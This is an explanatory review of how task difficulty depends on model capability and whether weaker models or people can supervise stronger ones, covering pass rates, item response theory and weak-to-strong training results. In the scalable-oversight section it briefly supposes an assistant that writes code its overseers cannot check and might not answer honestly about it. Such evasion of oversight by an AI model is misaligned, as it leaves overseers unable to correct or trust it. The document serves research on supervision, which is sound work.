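# Task difficulty and model capability: can weaker models supervise stronger ones?

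## What the question is and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text and answers a prompt by producing text. Developers increasingly use one model to train, check or grade another. Whether that works depends a good deal on how hard the task is, which varies with the model attempting it.

In one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the task is to count the ordered pairs (x, y) of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so every solution lies on one of two lines. The first line contains 51 allowed points and the second contains 67. Both lines pass through (0, 0), which should count only once, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

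Suppose that a small model reaches 117 once in fifty tries and a large one three times in four. Is the problem hard? For the small model it is nearly out of reach. For the large one it is mostly routine, with the occasional slip. (The two rates are invented, and both models are modest ones. Leading systems reached gold-medal scores at the much harder International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.)

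A model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts can diverge early and reach different answers. The pass rate, which papers often write as pass@1, is the probability that a model answers a given question correctly in one sampled attempt. Here it is 0.02 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one. Relative difficulty is the difficulty of a task for a particular model. The pass rate is the usual way to measure it, though more formal measures place tasks and models on a common scale.

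Researchers estimate a model's pass rate by asking it the same question repeatedly. *MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard for recent mathematics competitions, gives each model four attempts at each problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, drew 2,048 samples per question. The number of attempts matters most on hard problems. A model with a true pass rate of 0.02 will fail all four attempts about 92% of the time, making it indistinguishable from a model that can never solve the problem.

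A pass rate concerns one question, while capability is broader. Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. These conditions include which tools the model has and how long it may work. Their report also describes current capabilities as "jagged", because a model can excel at difficult tests and still fail at some basic tasks. An overall ranking of two models may therefore not hold for every item, so it is safest to use "weaker" and "stronger" to mean weaker and stronger at the task in question.

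### Labels, preference pairs and rewards

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Developers then make it useful through further training stages, together called post-training. These stages require information about which answers are good.

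The simplest form is a label, an answer or verdict that is attached to an example and that training treats as correct. For the competition problem, the label could be the number 117 or a full worked solution. For screening computer code, it could be the word "safe" or "unsafe". Fine-tuning on labels adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the labelled answer more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the label is right, so if somebody has written 118 by mistake, training makes 118 more probable.

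Many tasks have no single right answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good reply has to be clear, accurate and complete. For such tasks, developers often collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair even if both answers are wrong, as long as the label is sound. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on these pairs. The older method first uses them to train a separate reward model, which assigns a score to any prompt and answer.

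That score is one kind of reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained to imitate human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a short program can extract the final number from the model's answer, compare it with the known solution, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can run the model's program on test inputs.

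A person who supervises by writing labels, such as solutions, chooses what goes into them, but a person or model that supervises by giving rewards must judge whatever the learner produces, including approaches the supervisor would never have thought of.

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. The number-matching program is a very good verifier, but only because somebody already had the answer. Without an answer key, a verifier has to judge the reasoning. For example, a solution to the competition problem might factor the equation properly, correctly count 51 points on one line and 67 on the other, and conclude that there are 118 pairs. This counts the origin twice, since it lies on both lines. A verifier that checks the written steps one at a time could easily miss the mistake, because it is an omission. Verifiers can supply rewards during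 training and, afterwards, pick one answer out of several.

### When the supervisor is the weaker party

All of these methods assume that a person or another system can tell good answers from bad ones. That assumption is reasonable when the supervisor is better at the task than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The people who asked for it can't reliably tell whether the code does what they intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They can still rate the work as good or bad, and training will still use those ratings.

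Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) focuses on training, and considers where accurate supervision can come from when a task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

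The weaker party can be a model instead of a person. A developer might have an older model whose behaviour it has studied for a long time and has reason to trust, and a new model that is more capable and less familiar. Having the old model grade the new one costs little and can cover far more output than people could read. Researchers can also use this arrangement to study in advance how people could supervise more capable systems, with a small model standing in for the people and a large one for the future system. The weak supervisor is the less capable model or person whose labels, rewards or verdicts are used to train or check a more capable model. The strong student is the more capable model that trains on this output.

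Using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reverses the usual arrangement. In distillation, a common and efficient training method, a smaller model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful one, and imitation is useful because the teacher is more capable. A strong student that perfectly imitates a weak supervisor ends up worse than it could have been.

### Labeller, learner and solver

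"Hard for a model" can mean at least three things: that a task is hard for the model to judge, to learn from or to solve.

The labeller must judge the task, which means giving the answer, choosing the better of two, or accepting or rejecting a solution. A model that could never solve the competition problem can easily label it with the answer key. Without the key, the labeller has to notice the double-counted point. Judging is often easier than solving, since a reader can follow a factorization they would not have found. But this depends on the task, and it helps little with the million lines of code.

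The learner must be able to learn from the label or reward, and a correct label does not guarantee this. In reinforcement learning, the training method compares a model's attempts at the same question and shifts the model towards the better ones, so if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there are no better attempts to shift towards. Lambert describes a common practice of sampling perhaps 16 answers to each question before training and keeping only the questions that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time. The large model's 75% falls within that range, but the small model's 2% is far below it. In about 72% of cases, a batch of 16 attempts from the small model would contain no correct answer, so the model would learn nothing from the batch even if the verifier were flawless.

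The difficulty of a preference pair may also depend on the model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair can be too difficult for one model to learn from but suitable for a larger one, even when the label is right. Excessive difficulty is a different problem from a wrong label, but the two are easy to confuse because the pairs a model struggles to learn may also be the ones annotators struggled to judge.

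The solver must answer the question once training is over. A pass rate describes this role most directly, and Snell and colleagues define a question's difficulty by the success rate of the model that has to answer it.

The same item can be easy in one role and hard in another. A competition problem with a published answer is easy to label but may be useless to a small learner. The long program in the example from Burns and colleagues is more worrying because the solver can produce it easily but the labeller cannot tell whether it is any good. One model can also have several roles. A model that grades its own attempts is both solver and labeller, and if it then trains on those grades, it is also the learner. Calling data "too hard" is therefore not very informative without specifying for which model and in which role.

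### The two questions

The first question is whether a weaker supervisor can be useful to a stronger model. Burns and colleagues give reasons to expect either answer. Training rewards the stronger model, the student, for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so we would expect it to learn to imitate the supervisor. But a strong model has usually learned a great deal about the task during pre-training. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities is wanted, and rough labels might be enough for that.

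What a student learns from a supervisor's labels depends a good deal on whether the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If a supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, a student that sees enough examples can often still learn the underlying rule. A weak supervisor's errors are unlikely to be random. They depend on the example, and many of them probably fall on the examples that the supervisor finds hard. A supervisor that always misses the double-counted point will accept 118 here and make the corresponding mistake on every similar problem. Because the mistake is consistent, it looks to the student just like a rule it should learn.

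The second question is whether extra test-time compute can replace capability, so that a small model given enough of it performs like a large one. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning before answering, revising a first draft, searching through partial solutions, or trying many times. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N answers and a verifier keeps the one it scores highest.

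If the small model makes 69 attempts at the competition problem, the chance that at least one is correct reaches 75%, the same as for a single attempt by the large model. But on average only one or two of the 69 answers will be correct, and they still have to be identified. This is easy with an answer key, but anyone who has the key doesn't need the model. Without a key, the small model's success depends on the verifier. The 69 attempts also save money only if each costs less than a sixty-ninth as much as one attempt by the large model.

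Both questions apply when the supervisor is the model doing the extra thinking. A verdict on another model's solution is also an answer, so a weak supervisor could reason for longer before giving one, or produce many verdicts and combine them. If extra inference can replace capability, this might make an older, trusted model good enough to supervise a stronger one. But the stronger model can also use more computation, so the supervisor could improve while the gap between them stays the same.

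## How difficulty is measured against a model's ability

Whether a supervisor is good enough for a task depends on how hard the task is for that supervisor. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often the model succeeds. Other methods pool the results of many models, or use tasks whose difficulty the researcher can adjust. Some of these methods assume that all models find the same tasks harder, which would limit what a weaker supervisor could contribute.

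### One model's pass rate

MATH is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up of competition problems with hand-assigned difficulty levels. Instead of using those levels, Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by how often their base model, PaLM 2-S*, solved each problem. They sampled 2,048 answers to each of 500 test problems, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by pass rate, the share of answers that were correct.

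The groups were meant to predict how much a question would benefit from extra test-time compute, and they did so better than the hand-assigned levels. This is probably because a MATH level is the same for every model, while the benefit of extra attempts depends on how often the model being tested gets the answer right. For example, a problem may have a high level because it needs an idea that few students know, but that idea may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

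A pass rate requires an answer key, which is usually missing when a model is in real use. Snell and colleagues therefore also sorted the problems without one, using a trained verifier's average score for the 2,048 answers to each problem. The results were similar. But errors in the verifier can distort the sorting, so a problem will look easy if the verifier gives high scores to a common wrong answer. Sorting 500 problems this way also takes about a million answers, and Snell and colleagues did not count that compute in their comparisons. They suggest training a model to predict success from the question alone.

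Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes, which are simple predictors that read a model's internal activations, to estimate the model's pass rate before it had written anything. On competition mathematics, the predicted and measured pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.64 for two small mathematics models. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Probes can therefore estimate difficulty with little compute, but in this test their estimates were least reliable when the model reasoned longest.

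Equal groups have a drawback when the model is strong. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 76.2% of the MATH problems more than 80% of the time. If we sorted the problems into fifths by their difficulty for this model, it would reliably solve every problem in the three easiest groups and most of those in the fourth. Level four of five would therefore mean something quite different for this model than for PaLM 2-S*.

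Liu and colleagues use fixed thresholds instead. A problem is easy for a model that solves it more than 50% of the time, medium between 10% and 50%, and hard below 10%. The competition problem with 117 solutions is easy for the large model, at 75%, and hard for the small one, at 2%. The labels mean the same thing for every model, but the groups can differ greatly in size, and a strong model may have almost no hard problems.

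Even with fixed thresholds, a model's success rate depends on how much reasoning effort it uses. When Lugoloobi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer each mathematics question five times and took the most common answer, its success rate was 86.6% at low effort and 92.0% at high. A supervisor's pass rate is therefore informative only if measured under the conditions in which it will supervise.

### Item response theory

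*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) defines a question's difficulty by the average accuracy of eight models over all their attempts at it. This gives one number per question, but the number depends on which models are in the pool. It also doesn't show which models succeeded. An average of 50% could mean that every model solves the question half the time, or that four models always solve it and the other four never do.

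Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, a formula that Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the probability P of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters. When they are equal, the probability is 50%.

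On a question of difficulty 1, a language model with ability −1 is 2 below the difficulty, so its probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. A model with ability 2 is 1 above the difficulty, so its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. On a question of difficulty 3, the same two models would have about a 2% and a 27% chance. The stronger model's odds of success are about 20 times the weaker model's on every question.

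Researchers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that best fit a table of which models answered which questions correctly. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. They fitted the Rasch model separately to six datasets covering school science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each dataset had between 756 and 12,032 questions, with answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. They then divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty to study how training a model on one level affects its performance on the others.

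The difficulty estimates were checked on models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the fitting. These models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of tasks to the hardest, so the estimates carried over to new models, at least on average.

If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as average accuracy does. It adds a scale on which distances have a meaning, and a way to compare models that answered different questions.

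### Difficulty for people

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty estimates with several human-based measures, such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps, and question and answer length. Most of the rank correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, followed by 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Neither relationship held on other tests. The correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test.

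This is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it may appear, because few of these measures record how people actually performed. A long answer isn't necessarily hard for a person either. Studies with actual exam results or dedicated difficulty ratings often find more agreement, though their figures vary widely:

- For programming exams, *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.866 between the pass rates of AI systems and students. The number of problems was evidently small, since even so high a correlation had a p-value of only 0.012. The AI systems also did much better than the students on some of the harder problems.
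- For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics, and the average accuracy of language models. The negative sign is expected, since accuracy should fall as difficulty rises.
- For medical licensing and certification questions, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.27 to 0.39 between the most informative signals from models' answers and the questions' measured difficulty.

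Reasoning at length seems to widen the difference between what is hard for students and what is hard for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 American competition problems with difficulty scores derived from students' results. They compared those scores with the difficulty that their probes predicted for GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation was about 0.65 at low reasoning effort and about 0.45 at high effort. At high effort, the model was better at problems that students find hard, so its remaining failures were less related to the students' difficulty scores.

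These results suggest checking human judgments of which tasks are hard against the weak supervisor's own pass rate. People choosing tasks for a weak supervisor will probably start from their own judgment, which is a reasonable first guess.

### Tasks of controlled size

Researchers can also generate tasks whose difficulty they set directly. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used four such tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list ("index"). Each task has a size, such as how many numbers to add, and a short program can compute the right answer at any size. Laber and colleagues tested sizes from 2 to 500, with 100 random instances of each, on five models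 from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The success rate fell roughly exponentially as the tasks grew. The fitted formula is

P = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−size / scale)

where the start is the success rate for an imaginary task of size zero and the floor is the rate that remains for very large tasks. The scale describes how quickly performance falls between the two, and Laber and colleagues treat it as their measure of capability. On addition it was about 26 for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model.

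Suppose the task is to add 100 numbers and, for simplicity, the start is 1 and the floor is 0. The small model succeeds with probability exp(−100/26.4), about 2%, and the large one with probability exp(−100/363.5), about 76%. It is as if each additional number carried a fixed risk of an error that makes the answer wrong, about 3.7% for the small model and 0.3% for the large one. These risks compound over 100 numbers, so the small model almost always fails while the large one usually succeeds.

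Larger models could handle larger tasks, but task size grew more slowly than the number of parameters. On addition, the scale grew as the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so a model with twice as many parameters can add lists about 60% longer at the same success rate.

The formula needs some care on yes-or-no tasks. On the bracket task, the larger models levelled off near 50%, the score expected from guessing, while the smaller ones fell towards zero because they often gave no answer. The results also come from a single model family and four narrow tasks, so the exponent may well differ for other models or for less artificial work.

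### Do all models find the same tasks hard?

Difficulty could be relative to a model in two ways. Models might share one ordering of tasks from easy to hard and differ only in how far along it they get. Or the ordering itself might differ, so that task A is easier than task B for one model and harder for another.

The Rasch model assumes that each question has a single difficulty that applies to every model, so a question with a lower difficulty is easier for all of them. It also implies that a model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that the Rasch model follows mathematically if a model's total score contains everything the test reveals about its ability, so it is easy to adopt the assumption without noticing. The paper also uses the assumption to find faulty questions. When stronger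 models tend to get a question wrong and weaker ones tend to get it right, the cause may be an error in the answer key rather than a difference between the models.

A common extension also gives each question a slope, which describes how sharply success rises with ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stronger model is still more likely than a weaker one to succeed on any given question. But which of two questions is easier can now depend on the model's ability. Suppose question A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and question B has difficulty 1 and slope 3. A model with ability 0 has a 50% chance on A and a 5% chance on B. At ability 3, the chances are 95% on A and nearly 100% on B, so B is the easier question.

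Several findings, including the Qwen3 check by Kordi and colleagues, support a shared ordering of difficulty across models. Gao and colleagues found that models learn preference pairs in a consistent order. *RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions that were hard mainly for one family of models, using 35,550 questions and 30 models. Only 246 questions (0.69%) met its criterion, and none of them was among the 1,000 hardest. However, the criterion would have missed milder differences, because it required a single family to account for more than 90% of a question's difficulty score.

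*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of models from different developers become more alike as capability rises. On questions about professional knowledge, *ORQA* (2026) reports correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 between various recent models in which questions they answered correctly. This is weaker support than it appears, because correlations that high are possible only when two models have almost the same accuracy. If one model got 30% right and another 50%, the correlation could not exceed about 0.65 even if the stronger model answered every question that the weaker one did. The correlations also depend on how the questions were selected. *ORQA* excluded every question that three of the models all answered correctly, and two of those three correlated at just 0.07.

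Scores on whole benchmarks also tend to be correlated across models. In a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, a single factor explained 75% of the variance (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026). Other analyses reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) find several factors, and one of these analyses has separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the number of factors beyond the first depends as much on the rule for counting them as on the data. But two models can have similar benchmark scores while succeeding on different questions, because each score is an average over many questions.

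Luo and colleagues examined this possibility with 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers, yet exactly one of them was right on 2,158 questions. This disagreement alone is not enough to rule out a shared ordering, because two identical models that each had a 50% chance on every question would disagree on about half of them.

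Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". BgGPT got all of the "Yes" questions right and all of the "No" questions wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Neither chance nor any single ordering of the questions by difficulty can explain this disagreement. This may be weak evidence about reasoning, though, since a model that always gives the same answer would get the same results. Luo and colleagues therefore added terms for each model's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. Even with those terms, allowing for further differences between models improved predictions of held-out responses, so the answer format was only part of the explanation.

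The results from Laber and colleagues contain a reversal that is harder to attribute to format, since both tasks require a numerical answer. The table gives the fitted scales at the recommended sampling setting.

| Model size | Scale on addition | Scale on index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26 | 75 |
| 7B | 67 | 202 |
| 14B | 131 | 615 |
| 32B | 212 | 287 |
| 70B | 364 | 679 |

The 32B model is better than the 14B model at addition and much worse at finding an item in a list. With the start again taken as 1 and the floor as 0, the 14B model has about a 47% chance of adding 100 numbers correctly and a 61% chance of finding an item in a list of 300. For the 32B model, the chances are 62% and 35%. The addition is harder for the 14B model and the list search is harder for the 32B model, so no single ordering of the tasks by difficulty fits both.

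Reversals can also appear within one subject. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, paired each question with a strictly harder one and found that models sometimes solved the harder question but failed the easier one. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%. Some of these failures were probably random, since a model that solves an easy question 95% of the time will occasionally fail it and still solve the harder one. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found a similar pattern across whole groups of medical questions, where random failures matter less. Most models did worse as questions got harder, but codex-mini, one of the strongest, scored 88.5% on the easiest group and 98.1% on the next easiest.

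Researchers keep using the Rasch model even if orderings differ, partly because more flexible formulas need more data. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared the Rasch model with richer alternatives using nine reference models. The alternatives fitted the known responses better, but they were worse at predicting held-out responses in three of four categories. Convenience is another reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and whole benchmarks on one scale, while acknowledging that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities.

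A shared ordering seems to be a good approximation when two models are far apart in ability. In the experiments by Laber and colleagues, the 70B model had a much larger scale than the 1.5B model on both tasks in the table. The approximation is less safe when the models are close in ability or the answer format changes. If the Rasch model were exactly right, a weak supervisor would be less likely than its student to answer any given question correctly. If the orderings differ, a supervisor that is weaker overall can still be the better judge of some tasks, as the 14B model might be if it checked the 32B model's list lookups.

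## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

A weak supervisor may be useful even if it is worse than the student at every task, since its labels may only need to bring out what the student already knows. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with pairs of language models, and much of the later research uses their procedure.

### The procedure

The experiment needs a task with known correct labels, so that researchers can check the results. It has three steps:

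1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on half of the training examples, using the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels the other half, and the researchers fine-tune a large model on those labels, without the correct ones. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

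The researchers then test all three models on new examples and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all its labels had been correct. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

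A student can have a high PGR without being highly accurate. The student in this example is still wrong 30% of the time. With the same ceiling, a supervisor at 78% and a student at 79% would also give a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Results on language, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest. They tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. In the second, chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. In the third, reward modelling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

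| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers |

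Students almost always did better than their supervisors. The results were weakest for reward modelling, which is unfortunate because developers use reward models to train assistants. On chess, the PGR fell as the student grew larger. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so a positive PGR shows only that the student beat its supervisor, not that the training improved the student.

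Having the small model train a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next size up, helped for chess. It did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

The largest improvement came from the confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and plain fine-tuning penalizes the student for departing from the supervisor's labels. The confidence loss adds a second penalty for departing from the student's own best guess:

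loss = (1 − α) × distance from the supervisor's label + α × distance from the student's own yes or no

The distance is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. For the largest students, the weight α rose from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.9, plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.4, which would change its answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student still answers "yes".

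With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made small students slightly worse, presumably because their own guesses were less reliable. The method also requires knowing roughly how often each answer is correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they could set the threshold for "yes" at the median of each batch. A task like writing an essay has no obvious equivalent.

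### Why a student can beat its teacher

One reason is that the student already represents the task. The largest models in the study did about as well on many language tasks when given five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, so most of what they knew can't have come from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made this knowledge easier to extract. A linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the student's original activations and 78% after the student had trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

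The other reason is that some of the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. Take 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the supervisor gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Suppose that the student agrees with the supervisor on 54 of the 60 and on only 24 of the 40. It is then right on 54 + 16 = 70 questions. It has copied more than half of the supervisor's mistakes and still gained ten points, because it copied correct answers more reliably than wrong ones. (These numbers are invented, but Burns and colleagues did find that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means that they were copying some mistakes.)

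Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, though we might expect the opposite because larger models can learn more complicated patterns. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers a related explanation, that the supervisor and student know different things and the student ends up with some of both models' knowledge.

How much the student gains therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions, using linear classifiers built on a language model's activations. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student learned to reproduce its answers almost perfectly and improved very little. In another version, they randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the first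 supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

They then repeated the comparison with fine-tuned language models, again keeping the number of wrong labels fixed. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained strong model was most or least sure. PGRs varied widely. The students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions. A supervisor's accuracy is thus a poor guide to its usefulness unless we also know something about which kinds of questions it gets wrong.

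Even when a student starts well, it may learn its supervisor's errors later in training. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. The student was learning the supervisor's errors, and this can't be ordinary memorization because no example had been repeated. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The timing mattered less with the confidence loss.

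*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that removing the labels that look wrong can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student then does badly on hard ones. The paper's method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of 1 for some models on mathematics. Another strategy is to train only on easy examples with good labels.

### Gain and disagreement

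In some settings, the student's gain has a simple mathematical lower bound. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measured error as the average squared difference from the correct answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the teacher's. Under certain assumptions,

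student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

so the student improves on the teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to imitate it.

We can see why with a drawing in which each point stands for one complete set of answers, and the squared distance between two points is the squared difference between those sets. The correct answers are at (0, 0) and the teacher's are at (3, 4), so the teacher's error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student can only reach points on the horizontal axis, and training takes it to the one nearest the teacher, (3, 0). Its error is now 3² = 9 and its misfit is 4² = 16, which by Pythagoras's theorem add up to the teacher's error of 25. The student has copied the horizontal part of the teacher's error but not the vertical part, which it could not represent.

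The general proof uses the same idea, with three assumptions:

- The correct answers are among those the student can represent.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of the model, but it often fails when training changes all the weights.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the teacher, as if it had unlimited data.

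If the first and third hold only approximately, the result still holds with extra error terms, which can matter. In an experiment on a property of molecules, Charikar and colleagues trained students with eight different teachers, and all eight students had larger errors than the simple formula allows. The best student had an error of 1.07, against a predicted maximum of 0.90. The formula still identified the best student, and across all the experiments the gain was close to the misfit.

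Disagreeing with the teacher doesn't always improve the student. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the stronger one taught the weaker one, the misfit roughly matched the loss in accuracy. In the drawing, the correct answers would then lie off the student's axis, and moving away from the teacher could mean moving away from them.

Classification needs a different measure of error because the answers are categories. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy. They also relaxed the convexity assumption by letting the student combine several models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

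The possible gain is also limited. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for classification, the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the teacher's labels is meant to reduce this disagreement. If it eliminated the disagreement, the student would be exactly as good as the teacher, so the student can do better only if some disagreement remains. This fits the late decline in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

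The drawing also suggests why equally accurate teachers can produce students with very different errors. A teacher at (5, 0) and one at (0, 5) both have an error of 25, but the student inherits all of the first teacher's error and none of the second's. Li and Cai (2026) developed this idea in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn linearly from several supervisors. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

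Li and Cai constructed two situations that call for opposite decisions about which supervisor to trust more, but that look identical to a researcher without correct labels, even one with unlimited unlabelled data. Choosing between supervisors in such cases therefore requires some correct labels. The number required depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, rather than on the size of the student's representation.

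Researchers have also studied in theory how large the improvement can be and where it comes from. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in certain simple networks the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to about a quarter of what it was. Under other conditions, they found smaller gains or none.

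Most explanations assume the student has some advantage over the teacher, such as more capacity, stronger penalties on complicated solutions, or training that stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a student with none of these advantages and proposes that it may have too few labelled examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

### What pre-training contributes

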